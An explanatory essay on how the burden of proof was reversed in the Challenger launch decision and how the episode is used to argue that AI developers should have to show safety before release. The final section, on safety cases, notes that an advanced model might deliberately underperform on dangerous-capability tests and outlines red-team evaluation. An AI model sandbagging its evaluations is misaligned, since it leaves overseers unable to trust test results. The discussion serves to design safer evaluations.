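# The Reversed Burden of Proof in the Challenger Launch Decision and Its Use in Arguments About AI

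## What happened on the night before the launch, and who had to prove what?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two large solid rocket boosters strapped on to lift the shuttle off the pad. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters' motors, had advised NASA not to launch because they feared that cold weather would keep the rubber seals in those joints from working. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster contract, disputed the advice. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

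Several people who took part in the meeting testified that the contractor had to show that its hardware was not ready to fly, when ordinarily it had to show that it was. The episode has since become a standard warning about safety decisions, and people now cite it in arguments about what an AI company should have to show before it releases a system. The main record of the evening comes from the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, better known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former Secretary of State William Rogers.

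### Burden and standard of proof

The side with the burden of proof has to make the case, and it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a tenant moves out, the landlord finds a scratch on the floor, and nobody took photographs when the tenant moved in. The tenant gets the deposit back if the landlord has to prove that the tenant made the scratch, but loses it on the same evidence if the tenant has to prove that the scratch was already there.

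The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, which is separate from who has the burden of providing it. A neighbour's memory of the scratch might meet a low standard but not a high one, which might require a dated photograph. Someone can shift the burden to the other side, raise the standard, or do both, and the Challenger witnesses did not always say which they meant.

### The joint, the O-rings and the cold

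Thiokol shipped each motor in segments by rail from Utah to Florida, where crews stacked the segments at the launch site. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, describes the joint between segments. A tongue on the rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the rim of the next, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. The second ring was there in case the first failed.

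The first ring had to move before it could seal the joint. A leak check after assembly pushed it to the wrong side of its slot, so at ignition the gas pressure had to drive it 20 or 30 thousandths of an inch back across and squeeze it into the gap. The same pressure also bent the joint open, and if the gap grew wide enough, the second ring might no longer touch the metal. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's leading experts on the seals, gave rough timings at the Rogers Commission's hearing on 25 February 1986. He said the second ring would probably work as a backup for the first 170 thousandths of a second, was less likely to work from then until 330 thousandths, and could not be relied on after that. NASA had classed the joint as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle and that NASA did not count the second ring as a backup.

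Cold made the first O-ring slower to seal because it hardened the rubber and thickened the grease around it. Boisjoly compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In an earlier Thiokol bench test, engineers squeezed a short piece of O-ring between two plates and then drew the plates apart. At 100°F, the rubber sprang back and kept contact. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had still not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

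Evidence from earlier flights about the effect of cold was mixed. On the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, the O-rings were at a calculated 53°F, and two joints had blow-by (hot gas or soot escaping past an O-ring before it seals). Boisjoly had inspected the joints and found jet-black grease over long arcs of the ring. A flight in October 1985 also had blow-by, with its O-rings at 75°F, but the soot was greyer and covered a shorter arc. Boisjoly thought this difference showed that cold made blow-by worse. But Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, noted that ten motors flown at O-ring temperatures between those two had shown no blow-by.

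Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. The Rogers Commission found that as damage appeared, both raised the amount they considered acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalization of deviance.

### The normal rule

Before every flight, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of reviews at successively higher levels. First, each contractor certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready. Project managers at Marshall and the other centers reviewed those certificates, then the shuttle program manager in Houston did, and about two weeks before launch a senior official from NASA headquarters chaired the final review.

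Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's work on the shuttle motor, told the Rogers Commission that he had to stand before a very critical audience at Marshall and explain every defect, however minor, such as a loss of vacuum while a carbon-cloth part in the nozzle was curing. He also had to explain why he was sure the motor could fly with each defect. He found this unpleasant but thought it was quite right. Boisjoly faced the same treatment when he reported evidence of a problem, the blackened joints of January 1985. Almost everybody in the room challenged him, and he doubted that NASA would have kept flying if he had not seen the joints himself.

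On paper, the review process for Challenger's last flight worked as designed. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the booster program, signed the company's certificate on 9 January, and the final review took place on 15 January. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems anywhere in the chain of documents. Once the shuttle had its certificates, managers asked the contractors only to report new problems, or "constraints". An engineer who became worried on 27 January was therefore objecting to a motor that his own company had already declared ready.

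### The teleconference of 27 January

High crosswinds forced NASA to call off the launch on the 27th, and managers rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. At about 1 p.m. Eastern time, Lawrence Wear, a manager at Marshall, asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company had any concerns about the cold, and this question led to the dispute. An hour later Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the mission's managers that he had no constraints to report. His staff had looked at the effect of low temperatures on items such as the boosters' recovery batteries.

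In Utah, meanwhile, Thiokol's engineers had heard that the air might fall to 18°F overnight. McDonald, who was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launch, got them a better forecast of 22°F before dawn and about 26°F at launch time. The corresponding forecast for the O-rings was 29°F. He asked for a recommended launch temperature, with reasons, and he wanted engineers, not program managers, to make the decision.

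After a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy manager for the shuttle, thought Thiokol wanted a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. They arranged a second call for that evening. Before it, Lovingood told Reinartz that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted.

The second call began at about 8:45 p.m. with 34 participants, 16 from Marshall and 18 from Thiokol, in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol faxed its charts, many of them handwritten because there was no time to type them. Boisjoly went through the January 1985 damage and how cold affected the seal's timing. Marshall asked him to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". In a later account published by the Online Ethics Center, he recalled being asked this several times. He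 also recalled that Thiokol's general manager gave him a scolding look when he mentioned that he had been trying to get more data since October.

Lund then presented the conclusion that they should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. This was the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and its obvious weakness as a limit was that the same flight also had the worst soot. Neil Armstrong, the Commission's vice chairman, later pressed Lund on why 53°F was conservative when 57 or 62 might have been a better limit. Lund could only answer that warmer was probably better and that the data gave no clear dividing line.

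Mulloy asked Kilminster for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued for about five minutes that nothing in Thiokol's data changed the accepted case for flying. He said that blow-by had occurred at warm temperatures as well as cold ones, and that small-scale tests at 30°F had shown no leak. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who agreed with the 53°F limit, admitted at the hearing that he had found this argument very logical. Reinartz added that he understood the motor to be qualified from 40°F to 90°F, which made a 53°F limit look odd. McDonald pointed out that a launch at 29°F would be below that range. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was forecast to be 55°F, and not to the O-rings. At the hearing, Lund agreed that an O-ring at 29°F would have been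 about ten degrees colder than in any full-scale test.

At some point Mulloy made the remark people remember him for, asking whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April. He did not deny it, but told the Rogers Commission that it was part of a longer thought. He said that no launch rule for joint temperature existed and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. With a 53°F rule, he said, "we may not be able to launch until next April", and he wanted everyone to consider that carefully before jumping to conclusions. He also doubted that anyone outside the room in Florida had heard him. Russell, who was in Utah, had testified the day before that a comment about waiting until April was among those that made him feel pressure. McDonald recalled that another Marshall man on the call was calmer and thought morning air temperatures would be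 back in the fifties by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said that Thiokol's recommendation against launching appalled him, but added that he would not recommend launching over the company's objection. By his own account, he said "somewhat appalled" and was referring to how Thiokol had interpreted the data.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's people in Utah took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior executive there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson went up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad in front of them, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot again. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. The managers' one new point was that tests had shown an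 O-ring could still seal after losing about three times as much material as one had lost in January 1985. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He later explained that they could not determine from the data how fast the ring would move, so they had to use judgment rather than calculation. Rogers asked whether Mason's request hadn't put pressure on a subordinate. Mason said he hoped not, but acknowledged that it could be taken that way.

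Mason polled only the four managers, including himself. Russell, who was not polled, remembered wondering whether he would have the courage to say no if they asked him.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster returned to the line and read a recommendation to launch. He said that Thiokol still had concerns about temperature but that the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster did. After the teleconference ended, McDonald told the Marshall managers in the room that he would cancel the launch because of the O-rings, the ice on the pad, and the storm driving off the booster recovery ships. They told him that these were not his problems but that they would pass on his concerns.

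Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, that night about the recovery ships and the ice on the pad, but did not tell him about the O-rings. Mulloy considered that issue resolved and a matter for his own level of management. The shuttle lifted off at 11:38 the next morning.

### What the witnesses said about proof

The best-known statement of the reversal comes from Boisjoly, who was repeating a colleague's summary of the meeting, that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the total reverse of the usual position. Testifying later the same day, Russell told the Commission that he might have been that colleague. He had felt distinctly that Thiokol's side had "to prove that it was unsafe", and nothing like that had ever happened to him before. McDonald said much the same and credited the astronaut Robert Crippen with putting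 it best.

Lund's account carries more weight than any of these because he was the one who changed his vote. When Rogers asked him to explain the change, Lund said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "the roles kind of switched". He and his colleagues had looked for a way to show Marshall that the motor would not work, but he said "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He said he noticed the switch only several days later.

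There are two complaints here. The burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to wait, and the standard of proof, described as "beyond a shadow of a doubt" and "absolutely", was very high. At least in Lund's telling, what they had to prove had changed too. They had to show that the motor would fail, not just that the risk of launching was too high.

Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, saw that nobody could have met that demand. The two boosters had six such joints, and on launch day five held and one failed. Feynman told Boisjoly that if he had proved the seals would fail, he would have been wrong about five of them. Feynman said the cold had raised the probability of failure to an intolerable level, and Boisjoly agreed. On 27 January an engineer could give physical reasons for believing that, but no amount of time would have let him give the kind of proof Lund was looking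 for.

The reversed burden of proof also explains how inconclusive data could support a launch. Kilminster wrote in his fax that the temperature data were "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blow-by" and recommended launching. If the burden lies with those who want to fly, that uncertainty is a reason to wait.

Other participants described the discussion differently. Rogers asked Kilminster whether he had felt that the burden of proof was on him to show that the launch wasn't safe. Kilminster said "No", explaining that NASA had asked Thiokol to look at the data again, and it had. Mason had felt some pressure but put it "in the range of what we normally encounter", since NASA always tested a contractor's position, whatever it was. Hardy wrote in his statement to the Commission that the discussion was "not, in my view, uncharacteristic" of earlier ones on flight readiness. Mulloy denied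 having told Thiokol to reconsider. Marshall's managers also defended themselves in public the day after Rogers called the decision process "clearly flawed", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

Their evidence deserves more attention than it often gets. *The Challenger Accident* criticizes the Commission and most later writers for dismissing it, and argues that Marshall's people had studied the joint for years and sincerely believed it was safe. McDonald and Boisjoly also both remembered hearing Hardy promise not to launch over Thiokol's objection. On that evidence, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation, which was not to launch. Mason said he understood this, but Lund said he did not. Lund told Rogers that he couldn't predict what NASA would do, because Thiokol had already voted against launching and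 NASA hadn't accepted it.

### What the Commission found, and about whom

The Commission's chapter on the launch decision does include a formal finding about the burden of proof, but it concerns a different contractor, Rockwell International, and a different hazard, ice. Rockwell built the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carries the crew. Workers had left water running to keep the launch pad's pipes from bursting in the freeze, and by morning thick ice covered much of the tower. Rockwell's engineers worried that the ice would fly about at ignition and damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles.

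At a 9 a.m. meeting on the 28th, Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, told NASA that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Rockwell's division president thought this meant no. Aldrich, who ran the meeting, thought Rockwell was unwilling to give an unqualified yes because of a "small additional, but unquantifiable, risk". NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and they recommended going ahead. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, had told a NASA director that serious damage was probably unlikely but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen. He never said "no-go", but he did say that Rockwell could not prove the launch safe, "and normally that's what we were asked to do".

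The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and would not conclude that NASA had overridden a refusal. But it also called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable, and wrote that NASA seemed to want a contractor to prove that the launch was "not safe", when it should have required proof that the launch was safe. This criticism concerned Rockwell and the ice, not the O-ring teleconference, which involved a different contractor. The Commission determined that the ice did not cause the accident.

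The same chapter is harsher on Thiokol. It concludes that Thiokol's management reversed its position "at the urging of Marshall and contrary to the views of its engineers" to accommodate a major customer. The chapter prints at length the testimony of Boisjoly and Lund about having to prove the launch unsafe, but the findings that follow do not describe the decision that way. They criticize the waiving of launch constraints without senior management's knowledge, and Marshall's habit of keeping serious problems to itself.

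## Was the burden really reversed, and did that decide the outcome?

Thiokol's engineers remembered having to prove the launch unsafe, while several managers on the same call remembered an ordinary review. Both memories could be accurate. Contractors usually recommended flying and had to defend that recommendation, which was consistent with two rules, either that anyone who wants to fly must show that it is safe or that a contractor must prove whatever it recommends. The rules conflict only when a contractor recommends against flying, and no engineers had ever done that on the eve of a launch.

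Diane Vaughan argues, in effect, that NASA followed the second rule that evening. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she agrees with the engineers that the burden of proof shifted, but says "It shifted because the contractor position shifted". On this view, people at Marshall made the same demands of a recommendation not to fly that they had always made of a recommendation to fly.

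### A mistake made by following the rules

Vaughan started from the explanation most people took from the Rogers Commission, that Marshall's managers knew the launch was risky and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. She abandoned it after working through the original records in the National Archives, and explained why in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), written for wildland firefighters. By her account, the managers had complied with every NASA rule on launch decisions, that night and in the years before. The Thiokol engineers who objected to launching in the cold had also assessed the joint after earlier flights and repeatedly recommended flying despite O-ring damage. Some engineers supported the launch on the 27th, but the Commission called only the opponents to testify. All but two of the engineers, she says, agreed that Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely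 to convince managers.

The normalization of deviance, her explanation for how they got there, happened one flight at a time. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas ate away 0.053 inches of one ring, and engineers blamed a defect in the putty that shielded it. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, describe how later damage then counted as within experience as long as it was no deeper. Engineers also raised the pressure of the leak check from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, to stop the putty from hiding a bad seal. They expected the higher pressure to cause more erosion, so when erosion became common in 1985, they took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

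By January 1986, the accepted case for flying rested on years of signed reviews, and Thiokol's engineers had written much of it. They had a few hours to argue against it. According to Vaughan, they set themselves a deadline of 8:15 p.m. so that NASA could decide before crews began fueling the shuttle at about 12:30 a.m. They divided up the charts and never reviewed the full set together. Some charts came from earlier briefings that had recommended launching, and the set included the 30°F and 75°F results that Mulloy used to argue against the 53°F limit.

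This analysis was weak by NASA's usual standards, and Marshall's managers attacked it as they would have attacked any other. They would have had to defend it to their own superiors. Vaughan compares the people on the call to firefighters who can't bring themselves to drop their tools in a crisis. On the call, the tools were tough questioning, a demand for numbers, and respect for rank, all of which NASA had adopted to make launches safer.

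Her remedy is to set different standards of proof for launching and for stopping a launch. NASA was right to require numbers before a launch, but engineers' concern and hunches should have been enough to stop one. Under this rule, an engineer would still have to speak up, and could reasonably be asked to explain the physical basis for the worry, but wouldn't have to calculate how likely the failure was.

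One of Vaughan's findings complicates the engineers' story. While Thiokol's people were off the line, those in Florida and Alabama expected a cancellation, and Marshall's top decision maker was already listing whom to call. If that is right, Marshall was prepared to accept a recommendation not to fly even though Thiokol had not proved its case. The reversed burden affected the decision through Lund, in Utah. Marshall's questioning had left him with the impression that he had to prove the motor would fail, and nobody corrected it.

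The Rogers Commission explained the outcome differently. It thought the officials who made the final decision would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts, including Thiokol's first recommendation and its engineers' continuing opposition. This explanation is compatible with the engineers' explanation. Mulloy didn't report the dispute to those officials because he considered it resolved, and the reversed burden had resolved it.

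### The Columbia comparison

Chapter 8 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) distinguishes the standard of proof from what had to be proved more clearly than the Challenger witnesses did. The board wrote that engineers before both shuttle accidents faced the usual quantitative standard, but had to prove that flying was unsafe instead of safe. It added that the earlier analyses declaring the O-rings safe had also been incomplete and short of data. Both sides therefore had poor evidence, but managers asked only one side to improve it. The chapter cites Vaughan's book throughout, and a history volume published by NASA (2006) records that she urged some of the report's emphasis on the organization, so the board's account doesn't independently confirm hers.

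The second accident began 81.9 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, when a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers asked for military images of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images but didn't say how, and the engineers couldn't show that the damage was dangerous without them. The managers accepted a reassuring estimate from a computer model that Boeing's engineers had used 400 times outside its validated limits. The shuttle was lost on its return. The burden of proof closely resembled the one in the Challenger case, but the Columbia engineers' request was easier to grant because they wanted pictures, not a cancelled flight.

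### What the critics dispute

Robison and colleagues agree that NASA changed the burden of proof, and say this replaced a cautious way of deciding with one "congenial to high fliers". They concede that two flights with blow-by, one cold and one warm, were a weak basis for a general conclusion. But engineers facing uncertainty normally avoid unusual risks, and by that standard the two flights were reason enough to wait.

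Robison and colleagues also acknowledge that participants disagree about whether the burden shifted. Russell, one of the engineers who testified that it had, said elsewhere that the meeting was "very much like a Flight Readiness Review". His two statements are consistent if Vaughan is right that the form of the meeting was familiar and only the recommendation was new. Robison and colleagues base their own view partly on an inference. Because the boosters would fly below their 40°F certification limit, they can't see how NASA considered the boosters ready unless it assumed that the flight would succeed until someone proved otherwise. But Mulloy had another reason, because he mistakenly thought the 40°F limit applied to the propellant.

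Robert Allinson, who writes on management ethics, gives a more hostile reading in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998). He objects to calling the launch a mistake at all. Vaughan's book documents how senior officials cut safety staff and testing, and he doesn't think she can then treat the result as a routine error. He objects most to her conclusion that the decision could hardly have gone otherwise, since that seems to leave nobody responsible. The managers broke no rule when they kept the dispute from their superiors, but he doesn't accept that as a defense.

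Allinson has a point that the launch was not inevitable. McDonald worked in the same culture, under the same rules and schedule, and refused to sign the recommendation. Vaughan's evidence explains why launching seemed reasonable to the people who chose it, but it doesn't show that they had no choice. However, Allinson goes beyond the record on some facts. He says that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against flying, but the deciding vote was a poll of four managers, and Vaughan found engineers who supported the launch.

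Allinson argues that the burden of proof always lies with whoever wants to change the status quo, and that launching was the change. This doesn't settle much by itself, because Challenger had its certificates and a launch time by that evening, so Marshall's managers could say that Thiokol was the side asking for a change. Allinson also makes a better argument, that launching put seven lives at risk and waiting did not.

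Allinson also disputes the proof of safety that NASA thought it already had. Managers called the O-rings' threefold allowance for lost material a safety margin. He cites Feynman's reply that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load has no safety margin, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack. If Feynman was right, the people who wanted to fly had never properly met their burden of proof, and the engineers on the 27th were trying to overturn a finding that should not have stood.

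### One set of numbers, two decisions

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of the O-ring data from 23 earlier launches. In their introduction, which Cherry reprinted for statistics students in *Challenger*, they wrote that the key question was what would have counted as proof that launching was unsafe, and that any answer had to be a probability. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent.

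The same estimate, a 13 percent risk, can lead to either decision depending on who has to prove what. If Thiokol has to show that the joints will probably fail, 13 percent falls far short, so the shuttle flies. If NASA has to show that the risk is low, say under 5 percent, it can't, so the shuttle waits for a warmer day.

The choice of 5 percent matters too, because putting the burden on the right side does little good if the standard is too easy to meet. Allinson wondered in passing whether it would be enough for NASA to demonstrate 85 percent safety. If he meant an 85 percent chance of a safe flight, a 13 percent risk would have been acceptable. With a limit of 1 percent, even a launch at 60°F would not have met the standard.

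This example changes what each side has to show as well as who has to show it. An earlier calculation isolates the burden of proof. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to a 1988 review of NASA's risk methods, builds up the chance of failure at 31°F in steps:

- The first O-ring in a joint has an estimated 95 percent chance of erosion.
- Hot gas had got past about 29 percent of the rings that eroded.
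- In two of the seven cases where that happened, it had also eroded the second ring.
- Multiplying these three figures gives just under 8 percent for each joint.
- The last step is the chance that an eroded second ring fails completely, and no earlier flight had supplied an example.

The committee did not set a value for that last number. If it was 25 percent, each joint had about a 2 percent chance of failing, and the chance that at least one of the six would fail was about 11 percent. But the estimate was very uncertain. Even with the last number fixed at 25 percent, the committee's 90 percent interval ran from 1 percent to about 12 percent, and the committee stressed that the exercise was meant only to illustrate the method.

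Suppose everyone agrees that the highest acceptable risk is 5 percent, and each side has to meet the same standard of proof. If the risk could be anywhere from 1 to 12 percent, Thiokol can't show that it is above 5 percent, and NASA can't show that it is below. The launch decision then depends only on which side has the burden of proof.

Both calculations were made after the accident by people who knew which part had failed and had a full table of joint temperatures. In the National Academies table, the joints between segments had erosion or blow-by on all four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F, but on only three of the nineteen warmer flights.

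Edward Tufte, a specialist in the design of statistical graphics, blamed Thiokol's engineers for not making this pattern visible. He argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that none of their 13 charts properly related damage to temperature, and that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a single scatterplot of the two. Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 but received nothing. Robison and colleagues added that Tufte's plot mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and that its damage score obscured the engineers' greatest fear, that a cold ring might not seal at all.

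This defends the engineers well on what they could have charted that night, though one of the engineers Tufte criticized helped write it. If Lund already knew on the 27th about the ten motors that had flown at temperatures in between without blow-by, somebody at Thiokol had more temperature data than the charts showed. Robison and colleagues admit that the presentation had flaws, and Vaughan's account of the hurried charts is consistent with this. But Tufte's charge depends on the assumption that the engineers had to win the argument. Muddled charts count in favor of launching only if the people asking for a delay have the burden of proof.

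### What would waiting have cost?

Everyone who judges the teleconference knows that the joint failed, and that knowledge can bias their judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on human reasoning, argued in *Hindsight bias* (2007) that to prevent the accident, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the O-rings did beforehand, which would have cost far more than fixing the O-rings.

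He supports the general point with an experiment based on a real lawsuit over a flood. Of the people who learned only what the city had known in advance, 76 percent thought a flood so unlikely that the city needed no precautions. Of those who also learned that the flood had happened, 57 percent judged the city negligent. Telling a third group to avoid hindsight bias made practically no difference. Vaughan's remedy may also be a product of hindsight, and she herself describes it as something "we see in retrospect".

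Postponing the launch that night would have caused little expense or delay. The call ended more than an hour before fueling was due to start, so NASA could have cancelled without the expense of emptying the tank. A second launch window was available in the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. Vaughan mentions this window to defend the managers, since they could have waited a few hours if they had believed they were taking a serious risk. It also means that NASA could have taken a partial precaution at almost no expense.

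An afternoon launch would still have been too cold for Thiokol. The O-rings also warmed more slowly than the air. In January 1985, they were at 53°F when the air had reached 64°F. Even if the joints had warmed to 45°F, the National Academies formula, with the same 25 percent guess, gives a risk of about 8 percent instead of 11 percent. Waiting until later in the week would have helped more, if McDonald's memory of the forecast is right.

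Marshall's managers were also worried about later launches. A 53°F limit would have applied to all of them, and Vaughan thinks this is one reason the managers wanted such a tight argument for it. But the limit would not have blocked any of the 24 launches NASA had already made. Although it would have prevented launches on some winter mornings, that record makes a wait until April seem unlikely.

Yudkowsky's objection is about the whole policy, though, and how much that policy would have delayed launches depends on how many warnings looked equally serious. Shuttle engineers found problems after every flight, and NASA couldn't have stopped for all of them. The Challenger warning stood out even without hindsight. It was the first time engineers had recommended against a launch the night before, it concerned a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and the forecast temperature was far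 outside all flight experience. NASA was also able to stop for problems it took seriously. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board mentions faulty wiring and cracked parts that halted launches, sometimes for months. Still, Vaughan's rule would probably bring more than one such objection in 25 launches, because engineers who knew that a reasoned worry could stop a launch would voice more of them.

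The objection is stronger against what the engineers really wanted. According to Robison and colleagues, they believed that no shuttle should fly at any temperature until someone had found and fixed the cause of the blow-by. They had argued this to NASA in August 1985 and lost, because waiting for a new joint design would have grounded the shuttles for about two years. They proposed the 53°F limit because they thought they could still ask for that.

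## How is the episode used to argue that AI developers should have to show safety?

Writers on AI draw different lessons from Challenger. Some use it as an example of a disaster that forces an institution to take safety seriously. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years afterward and overhauled its technology and safety culture. These writers want AI companies to raise their standards before they have a comparable accident. Their argument is a reason to regulate early, but it does not settle who should have to show what before a release.

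The fullest use of the burden of proof comes from Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They argue that AI companies can complete every safety process and still drift toward catastrophe. Their evidence is three case studies: Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. From these and earlier research on organizations, they take four causes of drift:

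- pressure to produce
- treating past success as proof of safety
- safety information that never reaches the people who decide
- regulators who grow too close to the industry they oversee

They then look for the same four causes in AI companies.

One argument connects the burden of proof with pressure to produce. Its proponents say that a slipping launch schedule at NASA had "progressively reversed the burden of proof". They think the burden in AI has shifted in the same way, so that people who argue for caution have to overcome those who argue for speed.

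Barkett and colleagues make their most practical point about staged release, in which a company opens a model to more users step by step. If a thousand testers use a model for a month and the company hears of no serious harm, the model may be safe, or the testers may not have tried anything dangerous. Barkett and colleagues argue that a company repeats NASA's reversal of the burden of proof if it moves to the next stage unless someone shows that the model has failed. They want each new stage to require positive evidence of safety, and the authority to halt a release to be independent of the authority to ship it.

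The recommendation is sensible, but their account of the history is less reliable. The Challenger witnesses described a sudden change in the burden of proof on one evening, and so does Vaughan, whose work Barkett and colleagues rely on. The amount of O-ring damage that engineers accepted, by contrast, had changed gradually.

Barkett and colleagues also give thin evidence that the burden has shifted in AI. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018, before the current race to release chatbots and agents, so those works can suggest how competition might affect safety but can't document what companies do today. The word "shifted" also implies that AI developers once had to show that their systems were safe. It would be more accurate to say that they did not start out with the burden. NASA had the Flight Readiness Review and a rule about the burden, which it failed to apply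 to an unusual recommendation. AI still needs such a rule, and Barkett and colleagues themselves say that it has no mature standard to measure against.

A rule requiring companies to prove safety gives little protection if it lets them decide whether they have proved it. The 737 MAX case illustrates this. Boeing needed certification before airlines could fly the aircraft, so it formally had the burden of proof. But Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the US aviation regulator, did much of the safety analysis and certification.

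Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. They chose accidents with thorough records, which can show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. They also have no "smoking gun" for AI. Safety researchers have left AI companies and the companies have rewritten their policies, which fits the normalization of deviance but also fits organizations learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of company policies to tell the two apart, but leave that work to others. Companies are probably learning if the changes follow new safety information, and probably drifting if the changes follow competitors' moves. The paper also concedes that engineers can measure erosion on an O-ring, while it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behavior is a warning sign, and that people in AI are much more aware of these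 risks than NASA was.

### The same conclusion without Challenger

The forum post *Shifting the burden of proof* argues for putting the burden on AI developers and never mentions Challenger. Its model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires drug companies to test a medicine and win approval before selling it. The author objects to an attitude found among some people who test AI models for dangerous abilities, that a model counts as safe if the testers find nothing wrong. Set out in steps, with the third left implicit in the post, the argument is:

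1. Releasing a dangerous model could do far more harm than delaying a safe one.
2. Tests may miss the danger, so the evidence before a release will often be inconclusive.
3. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses.
4. Developers have more money, more expertise and better access to their models than outside testers, so they are better placed to produce the evidence.
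5. Developers should therefore have the burden, and a model whose safety is still in doubt should wait.

Challenger illustrates the third step well, since Thiokol's managers called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching anyway. It illustrates the first step much less well, because NASA could have waited a few days with little harm, while a long delay to a useful AI system might do a great deal of harm. The post compares the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity with getting safe AI a few years or decades sooner. A reader who thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely could accept the other steps and still reject the conclusion.

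Using the FDA as a model raised the same issue. One reader objected that the agency has kept comparatively safe and effective medicines from patients, and preferred aviation as an example. Another replied that too much caution mostly costs money in aviation but can lead to deaths in medicine, and that AI regulators will probably face the harder choice that drug regulators do.

### How a safety case assigns the burden

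Proposals to put the burden of proof on AI developers often rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from other industries and from accidents other than Challenger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces its development to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

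In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain how safety cases could work for the most capable AI models. They start from the rule that Thiokol's engineers expected NASA to follow, which is that a reviewer assumes a system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Neither they nor Feakins and colleagues mention Challenger. The developer writes the case, someone else inside or outside the company reviews it, and then it goes to the decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator.

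*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out steps for testing a developer's claim that its model can't help a terrorist make a biological weapon. A red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, works out how someone might use the model to make one. Testing that directly would be dangerous, so the team designs a safer substitute, such as a set of questions about weapons development, and treats a score above 50 percent as a sign of danger. The developer then trains the model further on good answers written by people, to bring out any ability it hasn't shown, and tests it again.

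If the model still scores below 50 percent, the developer has some evidence for its claim. But the developer also has to argue that the extra training would have brought out a hidden ability, since a model can do much better with careful prompting and an advanced one might deliberately underperform. It also has to argue that the model won't gain the ability after release, and that the red team was about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse the model.

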